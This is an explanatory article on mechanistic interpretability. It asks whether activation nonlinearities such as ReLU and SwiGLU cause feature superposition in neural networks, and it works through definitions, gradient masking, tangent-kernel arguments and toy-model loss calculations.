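# Does activation nonlinearity cause feature superposition in neural networks?

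## What superposition is and what it would mean for nonlinearity to cause it

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", and a dimension is one number in the list that makes up the layer's output. Researchers study superposition as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. Superposition makes this harder because if a layer holds ten thousand features in one thousand numbers, people can't interpret it one number at a time.

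Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its current form by training very small networks on artificial data. The idea is older than that paper, and Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) finds it in work on word embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. In the small networks, superposition appeared when the output passed through a nonlinear function but not when the network was purely linear. Whether nonlinearity therefore causes superposition depends a good deal on what "causes" means, and the word can have at least four meanings here.

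### Layers and activation functions

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving z = Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to each coordinate of z separately. Each coordinate is called a neuron, or unit. Without a nonlinear activation function, adding layers would not let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, since two linear layers in a row, W₂(W₁x), are equivalent to one layer with the matrix W₂W₁.

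The function that most of the theory assumes is the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU returns its input z when z is positive and αz otherwise, where α is a small number such as 0.01. Both functions are nonlinear, but Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, so z can be recovered from its output.

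Large language models mostly use something more elaborate. Noam Shazeer proposed the gated unit SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) it is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. In the notation of *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026):

SwiGLU(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)), where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

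The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A neuron is one coordinate of the product, where the gate branch scales the linear branch. SiLU is smooth and almost never outputs exactly zero, so a SwiGLU neuron is seldom "off" in the strict sense that a ReLU neuron can be. Shazeer's paper also covers a "bilinear" layer, which drops the activation function and multiplies two linear maps of the input together. That layer is still nonlinear, so an experiment that removes the activation function doesn't necessarily test a linear layer.

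### Features as directions

The usual picture of a representation is additive. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by the value fᵢ of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here d is the number of features and m will be the number of dimensions. The features are normally nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to h is linear. A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they conceded that this definition is slightly circular. A feature also doesn't have to lie along a single line. Anthropic's researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, consider the additive behaviour more fundamental than the one-dimensionality.

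A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, a number that grows exponentially with m. The cost of using them shows up when later computation tries to read a feature back. The simplest readout, or decoder, takes the dot product of h with the feature's own direction:

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

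The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the false signal that other features produce because their directions overlap with wᵢ.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. Suppose a network represents red, green and blue in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart. Dark red (red at 1/3, green and blue at 0) and salmon pink (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3 each) both map to the point (1/3, 0), so no readout can tell them apart. If at most two of the three primaries are ever present together, every point corresponds to only one colour. The appendix of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) compares interference to aliasing in signal processing, where too few measurements make different signals look alike.

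### When overlap counts as superposition

Overlap alone is cheap, since anyone can draw ten thousand arrows in a plane. A useful definition has to demand that the features survive, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supplied one. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold. Every feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of some other feature in the set. And there is a single decoder ψ that recovers each feature to within a tolerance ε, meaning that

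R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ] ≥ 1 − ε

R² is the share of the feature's variance that the readout accounts for. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout no better than always guessing the average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts this definition and adds a count of the features recoverable at once per dimension. The count is needed because a few overlapping directions can meet both conditions even in a layer with more dimensions than features. The layer holds more features than dimensions only when the count exceeds 1.

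The count also depends on which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h = f₁ − f₂, so their directions are +1 and −1. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder uses ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It is correct unless both features are present, when they cancel and both outputs are zero. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when each feature appears one time in a hundred. The best linear decoder has an R² of 1/2, however rare the features are. Under the definition with a strict tolerance, h therefore holds two features for a ReLU decoder and none for a linear one.

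The survey shows that any linear readout of d uncorrelated features with equal variance σ² from m dimensions has a total squared error of at least σ²(d − m). The average R² therefore cannot exceed m/d. For example, a linear readout from a thousand dimensions can explain at most a tenth of the variance of ten thousand such features.

There are two ways around this ceiling, and both bear on whether nonlinearity causes superposition. The first is correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of text, and found arrangements in which interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If the features vary together in no more than m independent ways, a linear readout can recover all of them exactly, a case the paper calls linear superposition. Under the definition, these all count as separate features,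 so superposition does not strictly require a nonlinearity. A sceptic may object that features which vary in only m independent ways were never really more than m features.

The other way around the ceiling is to use a different standard of error. The survey reports a theorem by Garg and colleagues that one fixed linear map can read any k simultaneously present features to within a fixed error on every input, with a width that grows with k² and only logarithmically with d. This is consistent with the ceiling because an error of 0.1 is small compared with a feature value of 1, but its square is ten times the variance of a feature present one time in a thousand. Whether a linear readout works for rare features therefore depends on whether the network needs low average error relative to each feature's variance or only needs to tell clearly whether the feature is present.

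### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the standard account that once features outnumber dimensions, they have to share neurons, which makes those neurons polysemantic. That inference is sound, but many readers also wrongly conclude that polysemantic neurons imply superposition.

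Take two neurons and two features, "French" and "mentions a dog", and let the first feature lie along one neuron's axis and the second along the other's. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' values become

n₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and n₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Each neuron now responds to French and to dogs. Yet the directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are still perpendicular, and (n₁ + n₂)/√2 gives back f₁ exactly. There are two features in two dimensions with no interference, hence no superposition, and both neurons are polysemantic. (A ReLU applied to n₁ would wipe it out whenever f₂ exceeded f₁, which is one reason to expect activation functions to pull features back towards the neuron axes.)

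Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, and there is evidence that the distinction matters. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed in networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. They also cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a real neuron, so labels based on such inputs are weak evidence of what a neuron represents. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other sources.

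### Two places to look

Superposition can occur in two quite different places in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. One is the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. The other is the MLP layers, which take that vector as input, expand it into a larger set of neurons, apply the activation function and add the result back to the stream.

Nanda's glossary calls superposition in the residual stream "bottleneck" superposition and associates it with storage. It is expected there because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a stream of 768 dimensions almost has to overlap its features. Superposition among the MLP neurons would mean computation, with n nonlinear units handling more than n features. Nanda expects this to be harder for a network because each neuron mixes its features before applying the activation function.

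No activation function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. If you applied an invertible matrix to the stream and its inverse to everything that reads from it, you would get an identical model with different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream lacks a privileged basis, meaning axes that the architecture makes special, whereas the MLP neurons have one. However, the stream's axes have a slight significance even without an activation function. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched units in one language model with units in another, then repeated the match after randomly rotating the coordinates. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. Earlier work suggests that the Adam optimiser may be the cause, because it adjusts each coordinate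 separately.

Even so, activation functions matter for the residual stream because the neurons that read from it are nonlinear. A ReLU neuron can discard interference from the stream just as the ReLU readout does in the one-number example. The activation function is therefore part of the decoder for the stream, and among the MLP neurons it also changes the representation itself.

### Three kinds of sparsity

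Arguments about superposition rely heavily on the word "sparse", which can refer to three different things. Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is present in the data. Activation sparsity is how few neurons are active, or matter, for a given input. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's connections are zero.

Feature sparsity can be high without any activation sparsity, because a feature that appears in one text in a thousand can spread across every neuron when it does appear. In SwiGLU models, exact zeros are rare, so activation sparsity has to mean that a few neurons account for most of the activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the most active neurons in gated layers represent much of the relevant information for a token. Weight sparsity can change while the activation function stays fixed. In work described by Shi and colleagues, Kong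 and colleagues split neurons into a larger number with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. Measures of polysemanticity fell, but because the change was to the connections, this is not evidence for or against ReLU as a cause of superposition.

### Four meanings of "cause"

The most modest claim is that nonlinearity makes recovery possible. With the directions held fixed, a nonlinear readout can recover features that a linear one cannot. The one-number example shows this for rare, independent features, but correlations between features limit how far the result extends. For interpretability, this means that a feature is not necessarily absent when a linear probe (a linear readout that a researcher fits to test for a feature) fails to find it. The feature may be present in a form that the network's own neurons can recover.

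A stronger claim is that nonlinearity makes overlap useful as well as possible, because overlap then lowers the loss, the error that training minimises. In the one-number example with p = 0.01, giving the whole dimension to one feature and guessing the average for the other leaves a total squared error of about 0.0099. Overlapping the two also leaves 0.0099 if the reader is the best linear one, but 0.0002 if the reader is a ReLU. Those who think nonlinearity makes superposition worthwhile rely on both this claim and the one about recovery. Their most direct opponents think that neuron-wise nonlinearity often makes overlap raise the loss inside a layer of neurons, where mixing features spoils what each neuron computes. If overlap does lower the loss, a more readable network of the same width will usually perform somewhat worse.

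Nonlinearity could also cause superposition through its effect on training. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, may not reach the arrangement with the lowest loss, and the activation function could steer it towards or away from overlapping directions, whichever arrangement is best. The view that limited width, sparse data and training cause superposition emphasises this sense of "cause", but gives the activation function a minor role. This matters in practice because it affects whether a different initialisation or training penalty could remove some of the overlap without increasing the loss.

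In the last sense, nonlinearity only makes a network appear to have superposition. Activation functions divide the input space into regions, each with a different set of active neurons, and a network might use those regions to tell features apart. Someone who looked only for directions would then find too many of them, overlapping, and mistake this for superposition. This sense matters to people who think features belong to regions, a view that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* set out. If they are right, researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sparse sums of many learned directions, are looking for the wrong kind of object.

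## How ReLU makes gradients and later features depend on which units are active

When a ReLU unit's weighted input is negative, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to its weights leave the output at zero. The unit then adds nothing to the network's output on that example, and its weights get no gradient from it. Two ideas about superposition start from this fact. The first, which is partly proved and partly conjecture, is that features can share units with little harm because training on one feature seldom disturbs the other. The second, which can be checked by hand, is that later layers can distinguish features by which units are active.

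### Activation patterns and gradients

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. Leaving out the biases, it is

f(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁ x

W₁x is the vector z of weighted inputs, and W₂ is a row of output weights v₁, v₂ and so on. D(x) is a diagonal matrix whose jth diagonal entry is 1 if zⱼ is positive and 0 otherwise. These diagonal entries are the activation pattern. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) describes them as gates that pass or stop each unit's weighted input.

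D(x) depends on x, but only in jumps. A small enough change in the input or the weights leaves it alone unless some zⱼ is exactly zero, so for the purpose of differentiation D(x) is a constant. Writing Dⱼ for its j-th diagonal entry and wⱼ for the weights into unit j, the gradients are:

- for the input: W₁ᵀ D(x) W₂ᵀ
- for the output weight vⱼ: Dⱼ zⱼ
- for the incoming weights wⱼ: Dⱼ vⱼ x

Training multiplies these weight gradients by the rate at which the loss changes with f. If unit j is off, Dⱼ is zero, so the gradients for its incoming weights and its outgoing weight are both zero, and the example changes none of those weights.

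The same formulas apply to a linear network, with every gate equal to one. Every example on which the network makes an error then changes the weights of every hidden unit, except weights that multiply a zero. The input gradient is also the same vector at every input.

Suppose three hidden units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with output weights 2, 3 and 1.

| Input | Weighted inputs | Activation pattern | Output | Input gradient |
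|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, −1, −0.5 | on, off, off | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (0, 1) | −1, 1, −0.5 | off, on, off | 3 | (−3, 3) |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.2, −0.2, 0.3 | on, off, on | 0.7 | (3, −1) |

The gradient at each input is the sum of the active units' incoming weights, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. At (1, 0.8) this is 2·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, −1). Raising x₁ increases the output at (1, 0) and decreases it at (0, 1). Without the ReLU, the network would compute 2x₂ − 1.5 and the gradient would be (0, 2) at all three points.

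Weight updates also depend on which units are active. Training on (1, 0) changes only the first unit's weights and training on (0, 1) changes only the second's, so neither update changes the output for the other example unless it is large enough to activate an inactive unit. Training on (1, 0.8) does change the output at (1, 0), because both inputs activate the first unit.

To first order, a gradient step on an input x changes the output at another input x′ in proportion to the dot product of their weight gradients:

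K(x, x′) = Σ Dⱼ(x) Dⱼ(x′) [zⱼ z′ⱼ + vⱼ² (x · x′)], summed over the units j

Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. Only units that are active for both inputs contribute to it. With the biases held fixed, K is 0 for the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 4.2 for the pair (1, 0) and (1, 0.8). In the linear version of the network, K is −1.75 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a step that raises the output at one lowers it at the other.

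Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended this to deep networks by following paths, each of which runs from one input through one unit per layer to the output. A path is active only if every unit on it is active. If two inputs share half of their active units in each of ten hidden layers, they share about one in a thousand of their active paths. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that, for very wide networks with the gates held fixed, K is proportional to the dot product of the inputs times the number of active paths they share.

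They also tested whether the patterns contain learned information. They copied the gates from one network into a second network with random initial weights, then trained only those weights. The second network generalised as well as an ordinary ReLU network when the gates came from late in the first network's training, but worse when they came from early in training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that ReLU networks store almost everything they learn in the gates. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that gradient descent can find suitable weights again once the gates are right.

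### How later units read features from the pattern

A later layer receives the units' outputs and not the list of which ones are on, but its own ReLU units can work that out. Suppose two units, s and c, hold three features. Feature A turns on both, giving (s, c) = (1, 1). Feature B turns on only s, giving (1, 0), and feature C turns on only c, giving (0, 1). Three units in the next layer can read them:

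- A: ReLU(s + c − 1)
- B: ReLU(s − c)
- C: ReLU(c − s)

When exactly one feature is present, its reader outputs 1 and the other two output 0. When none is present, all three output 0. Each reader computes a logical condition, such as "s and not c".

No linear map can do this. As vectors, A = B + C, so the output of a linear reader for A at (1, 1) must equal the sum of its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the correct outputs are 1, 0 and 0. Adding a bias would be enough if one of the three features were always present, since s + c − 1 is then correct for A even without the ReLU. But if an input can contain none of them, s + c − 1 gives −1 at (0, 0) instead of 0, and no other choice of weights and bias fits all four cases.

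The scheme fails when B and C occur together. Their sum is (1, 1), the same vector A produces, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. When A and B occur together, they give (2, 1), and the correct readers activate, but A's reader outputs twice the correct value. The scheme also requires each feature to be either fully present or absent. At half strength, A gives (0.5, 0.5) and its reader outputs zero.

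Other directions produce different errors. For three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the colour example, Shi and colleagues have each reader take the dot product with its own feature's direction and apply a ReLU. One feature at strength t gives t at its own reader and −t/2 at the others, which the ReLU clips to zero, so a single feature is read exactly at any strength. B and C together at equal strength now each read at half strength instead of looking like A. All three at equal strength cancel out, so every reader gives zero. If features can take any nonnegative strength, every choice of three directions in a plane confuses some combinations. The choice only determines which ones, and the loss is lowest when those combinations rarely occur.

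The limit of three does not apply to features that never occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a construction that stores any number of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions and recovers them without error. One way is to space the features evenly around a circle and give each reader a negative bias just large enough to keep its output at zero when a neighbouring feature is present. With 100 features, the directions need a length of about 22.5 and the biases must be about −506 for the correct reader to output 1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* therefore treats large weights combined with negative biases as suggestive evidence of superposition in trained models, while acknowledging that other things could produce the same pattern. The construction shows that a narrow vector can store many features, but not that a layer can compute more features than it has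 neurons, because it has as many readers as features.

### From masked gradients to superposition

In these examples the weights were chosen by hand. The argument that masked gradients lead a network to superposition during training goes like this:

1. A unit that is off for an example gets no gradient from it.
2. Features that rarely occur together mostly turn on different units, so training on one seldom moves weights that the other needs.
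3. Sharing units between such features therefore costs little.
4. Gradient descent therefore ends up storing more features than the layer has dimensions.

The statement about units that are off is exact for ReLU, but it is an assumption that features that rarely occur together turn on different units. Which units a feature turns on depends on the weights, so two features can rarely occur together in the data and still turn on many of the same units. In a wide layer with random weights and no biases, about half of the units are on for any given input, and two perpendicular inputs share about half of their active units.

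Work on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new examples, gives some idea of how little overlap between active units is needed to avoid interference. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) proves that the harm a gradient step on a new task does to an old one is at most proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the gradient. Changing few weights therefore does little harm, but the proof doesn't show that changing many does much. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) tested representations of increasing sparsity with ordinary gradient descent. Interference fell as sparsity rose, but forgetting remained a problem until only 40 of 9,000 entries were nonzero. If those 40 were chosen at random for each input, two inputs would have an average of 0.18 nonzero entries in common, while two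 perpendicular inputs to a random ReLU layer of 9,000 units would have about 2,250 active units in common.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) argues that sparse outputs prevent interference when only a final linear layer is learning, but don't guarantee this when the whole network is learning. This is because, for a general activation function σ, one term in the formula for K contains the outputs, σ(zⱼ)σ(z′ⱼ), and the other contains the slopes, σ′(zⱼ)σ′(z′ⱼ). Sparse outputs remove only the first term. *Elephant Neural Networks* (2023) therefore proposes activation functions whose values and slopes are both close to zero over most of their range. ReLU's value and slope are both zero for negative weighted inputs, but these make up only half of the possible range.

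A more basic problem is that a shared unit is, by definition, active for both features, so both change its weights, even if on different examples. The mask on hidden units protects features that use separate units, so it can't explain why sharing a unit would cause little interference.

If ReLU lets features share dimensions with little error, it must do so at the readout. In the earlier example, two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. When only the first is present, a linear readout for the second outputs −1 instead of 0, and gradient descent would change the directions to reduce that error. A ReLU readout outputs 0, so there is no error to correct.

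*Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a trained toy network. The network compresses features into a hidden layer and reconstructs them through a ReLU, using the same weights in both directions. Each training example contains a single feature, and a penalty on the hidden activations pushes each feature towards a single neuron. Sometimes two features start out with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, both are pushed to shrink, and one or both soon drop to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU clips the interference and no force separates the features. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision. Such collisions survived training and produced the polysemantic neurons mentioned earlier, in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The published version, Lecomte's *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports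 that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect to the penalty.

This is good evidence that sharing can persist once it has arisen by chance, but not that ReLU draws features together, since a zero gradient pushes them neither together nor apart. The result may also depend on features never occurring together in the training data. One commenter on the original post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes co-occurred. Someone replied that unrelated features seldom co-occur in practice, but agreed that the effect of varying the frequency should be measured.

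The gradient mask has no effect in a benign collision, because a correct output produces no gradient with or without it. The mask matters when both features are present. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.4, then h = 0.6, and the second reader outputs 0 instead of 0.4. Because that reader is inactive, its error sends no gradient back to the weights. The first reader outputs 0.6 instead of 1, and its error pushes the two directions to oppose each other less. The mask therefore removes part of the gradient that would discourage sharing, but only on examples where sharing causes errors.

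It is still a conjecture that masked gradients cause gradient descent to store more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found no superposition in their linear models, but comparing these with ReLU networks can't settle the question, because removing the ReLU changes the network's outputs as well as its gradients. A better test would keep the ReLU's output but let gradients pass through inactive units. If masking matters, features that sometimes occur together should then overlap less.

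There is also a rival explanation for why features share units. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to list an item's properties in one of several contexts. Some properties depended on the context and others did not. The contexts never occurred together, and there were enough hidden units for each context to have its own, yet no unit was specific to one context. One group of units was on for every input, and each of the other groups was on in every context but one. With five contexts, masking therefore screens out only a fifth of the training examples for each of these other groups.

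Jarvis and colleagues explain this by learning speed. A group of units learns only from the examples that activate it, and it learns faster when inputs and targets are more strongly correlated across those examples. Leaving examples out would have weakened the correlation. They proved that, for their three-context task with one hidden layer, the observed arrangement reduces the loss faster than any other that a ReLU network could implement. Sharing caused each group to make errors in some contexts, which the other groups had to learn to cancel. The network had more hidden units than it needed, so this is sharing of neurons and not superposition. Still, features that never occur together came to share units because sharing sped up learning, not because it was harmless.

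### What ReLU does to the angle between gradients

*Better NTK Conditioning* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares very wide networks with and without ReLU. For each input, it treats the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights as a vector, then measures the angle between the vectors for two inputs. In a linear network with random weights, this angle equals the angle between the inputs themselves. With ReLU, the angle between the gradients is larger than the angle between the inputs when the inputs are close together. This appears to support the gradient-sharing argument.

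Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, an earlier version of the work, give the exact relation. For one hidden layer, with θ the angle between the inputs in radians and φ the angle between their gradients, it reduces to

cos φ = (1 − θ/π) cos θ + sin θ / (2π)

The factor 1 − θ/π is the fraction of one input's active units that are also active for the other input, so the activation patterns account for most of the effect. Two inputs 10 degrees apart have gradients about 17 degrees apart, or about 39 degrees with ten hidden layers. Liu and colleagues find that as depth grows without limit, the angle between gradients approaches the same value for all pairs of inputs, about 75 degrees by the general formula.

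Wider angles between gradients help training because gradient descent takes a long time to give different outputs to two inputs whose gradients are nearly parallel. The condition number κ measures this difficulty as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of K values for the training set. In the theory of wide networks, the loss after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its initial value. Liu and Hui proved that ReLU lowers κ for one hidden layer on any dataset, and for deeper networks on a dataset of two similar inputs. They also measured κ on image and speech data, using networks with 512 units per layer and up to ten hidden layers. Deeper networks had a lower κ and trained faster.

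These results are about telling inputs apart. The angles are between whole inputs, in a space with one dimension for every weight in the network, whereas superposition concerns the directions of features within a layer that has too few dimensions for them. The theory also assumes unlimited width and random initial weights, so dimensions are not scarce and no features have been learned. In the layer's activations, where superposition would occur, ReLU moves the inputs slightly closer together. Two inputs 10 degrees apart end up 9.8 degrees apart after one layer.

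For unrelated inputs, however, ReLU makes the gradients more similar. Perpendicular inputs have perpendicular gradients in a wide linear network, but with one ReLU layer their gradients are 81 degrees apart. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the products zⱼz′ⱼ for shared active units can't cancel out. If perpendicular inputs represent unrelated features, training on one disturbs the other slightly more than it would in a linear network, at least at the start of training.

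### Smooth and gated activation functions

For ReLU, the same mask, a matrix of ones and zeros, determines both the outputs and the gradients. This exact mask doesn't carry over to most large language models, because SwiGLU neurons are seldom strictly off. It also doesn't hold for GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), which is SiLU with the sigmoid replaced by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For smooth functions like these, the factor that scales a unit's output differs from the slope that scales its gradient.

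| Weighted input z | ReLU output, slope | GELU output, slope | SiLU output, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.84, 1.08 | 0.73, 0.93 |
| −1 | 0, 0 | −0.16, −0.08 | −0.27, 0.07 |
| −3 | 0, 0 | −0.004, −0.01 | −0.14, −0.09 |

A unit with a moderately negative input therefore still receives a gradient from the example, but at less than a tenth of full strength and sometimes with the sign reversed. Features that would use separate ReLU units now interfere with each other slightly. The activation pattern also depends on the threshold researchers choose for counting a unit as off. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* suggests replacing the sharp boundaries between patterns with soft ones for such functions.

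A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and p, which get different gradients. If the neuron computes SiLU(g · x)(p · x), then, leaving aside the output weight, the gradient for p is SiLU(g · x) x and the gradient for g is SiLU′(g · x)(p · x) x. When g · x is zero, the neuron outputs zero and p gets no gradient. But the slope of SiLU at zero is one half, so g still gets a gradient unless p · x is also zero. Training can therefore still adjust when the gate opens, even on inputs where the neuron outputs zero. Using ReLU in the gate restores the exact mask, because a negative gate input gives both sets of weights zero gradient. A bilinear layer has no activation function and therefore no off region.

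Gating also affects how much unrelated inputs interfere with each other. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* compares two-layer ReLU networks with and without a linear branch that multiplies the ReLU output. With random initial weights, the linear branch multiplies K by approximately x · x′/d, where d here is the number of input dimensions. This factor is zero for perpendicular inputs, so on average it removes the interference that ReLU alone adds between them. The gated networks trained faster, but the gap between their training and test losses was about the same as without gating. Because the factor comes from the linear branch, this reduction in interference doesn't depend on switching units off.

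## The view that nonlinearity makes superposition worthwhile

Elhage and colleagues argue that overlapping features lowers a network's loss because a nonlinear function filters out most of the interference, and that this is why networks overlap them. Their main evidence is a comparison between two very small networks that differ only in whether a ReLU acts on the output. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research independently reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt about how these small networks behave. The implications for large networks are less clear, because several choices in the experiment's design favour superposition.

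### The toy model

Each example in the artificial data is a list of d independent feature values. Each value is nonzero with probability p, and nonzero values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The list represents the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, so the experimenters know exactly what the features are. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which represents how much a real task would depend on it.

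The network has to compress the d values into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then reconstruct them. It compresses them with a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions wᵢ, giving h = Wf. It then uses the same matrix, transposed, to reconstruct them. The two versions of the network differ only in this last step:

- linear: f̂ = Wᵀh + b
- ReLU: f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Gradient descent adjusts W and the biases b to minimise the average of Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)². No activation function acts on h, so the hidden layer resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. The output ReLU acts like later neurons that read from that stream.

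The main experiment has 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it. However sparse the data are, the linear network gives the five most important features perpendicular directions and outputs the average value for each of the other fifteen. The ReLU network does the same when every feature is always present, but it represents more than five as features become rarer. The less important features overlap first, in pairs that point in opposite directions, while the most important ones keep dimensions of their own. When features are rare enough, all the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues found much the same pattern with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

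An even smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, shows the progression clearly. When the features are always present, the network represents two of them. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

### Feature benefit and interference

Adapting earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear network as

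L ∝ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

They call the first part feature benefit. It falls to zero as each feature's direction approaches length 1. The second part is interference. Because the dot products are squared, every overlap adds to the loss, whether positive or negative. If the features are independent and equally sparse, sparsity changes only the variance of a feature, which is a constant multiplying the whole formula, so the linear network learns the same arrangement at every level of sparsity.

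There is no equally simple formula for the ReLU network, but its loss is a weighted sum of the losses on inputs with no features present, one feature present, two present and so on. If features are rare enough, the first two kinds of input dominate. On an empty input the loss is only a penalty on positive biases. On inputs with a single feature present at full strength, summed over which feature it is, the loss is

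L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The two parts are the same as before, except that the interference now passes through a ReLU. With zero biases, two features whose directions have a negative dot product add nothing to the second sum. An overlap of −1 increases the loss as much as an overlap of +1 in the linear network, but in the ReLU network it doesn't increase the loss as long as only one of the two features is present.

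Removing positive interference requires a negative bias, as it did for the features spaced around a circle. In a pentagon of directions with length 1, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have one of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference by itself. To remove the positive interference, the network could lengthen every direction to 1.2 and set every bias to −0.45. A single active feature at full strength would then give an output of 1, and the outputs for the other features would be 0. But a feature at half strength would give an output of only 0.28, and one below 0.31 would give 0. The trained networks use only a slight negative bias, which leaves some interference but distorts weak values less.

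Sparsity and the ReLU are therefore both necessary for this saving. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a notebook on the case of two features in one dimension, adds that the features must be nonnegative. If h = f₁ − f₂, then f₁ = −0.5 alone and f₂ = 0.5 alone would both give h = −0.5, and no readout could tell them apart.

### Two features in one dimension

We can compare the options exactly when there are two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature has a value between 0 and 1 when present, as in the toy model, whereas the features that shared one number earlier were either fully present or absent.

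One option is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and output the average value of the second. The error is then the variance of the second feature. Its average square is p/3 and its average is p/2, so the cost is

p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to use opposite directions, h = f₁ − f₂, with the same ReLU readout as in the earlier example, which makes errors only when both features are present. If f₁ is then the larger, the outputs are f₁ − f₂ and 0, so each is too low by f₂. The total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, so the error averages 1/3 on these inputs. They occur with probability p², which makes the cost

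p²/3

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, and overlap gives the lower loss when p is smaller. For rare features, the loss from overlap is much lower because it is proportional to p², while the loss from leaving a feature out is roughly proportional to p.

| p | One feature kept | Overlap, ReLU readout | Overlap, best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
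| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

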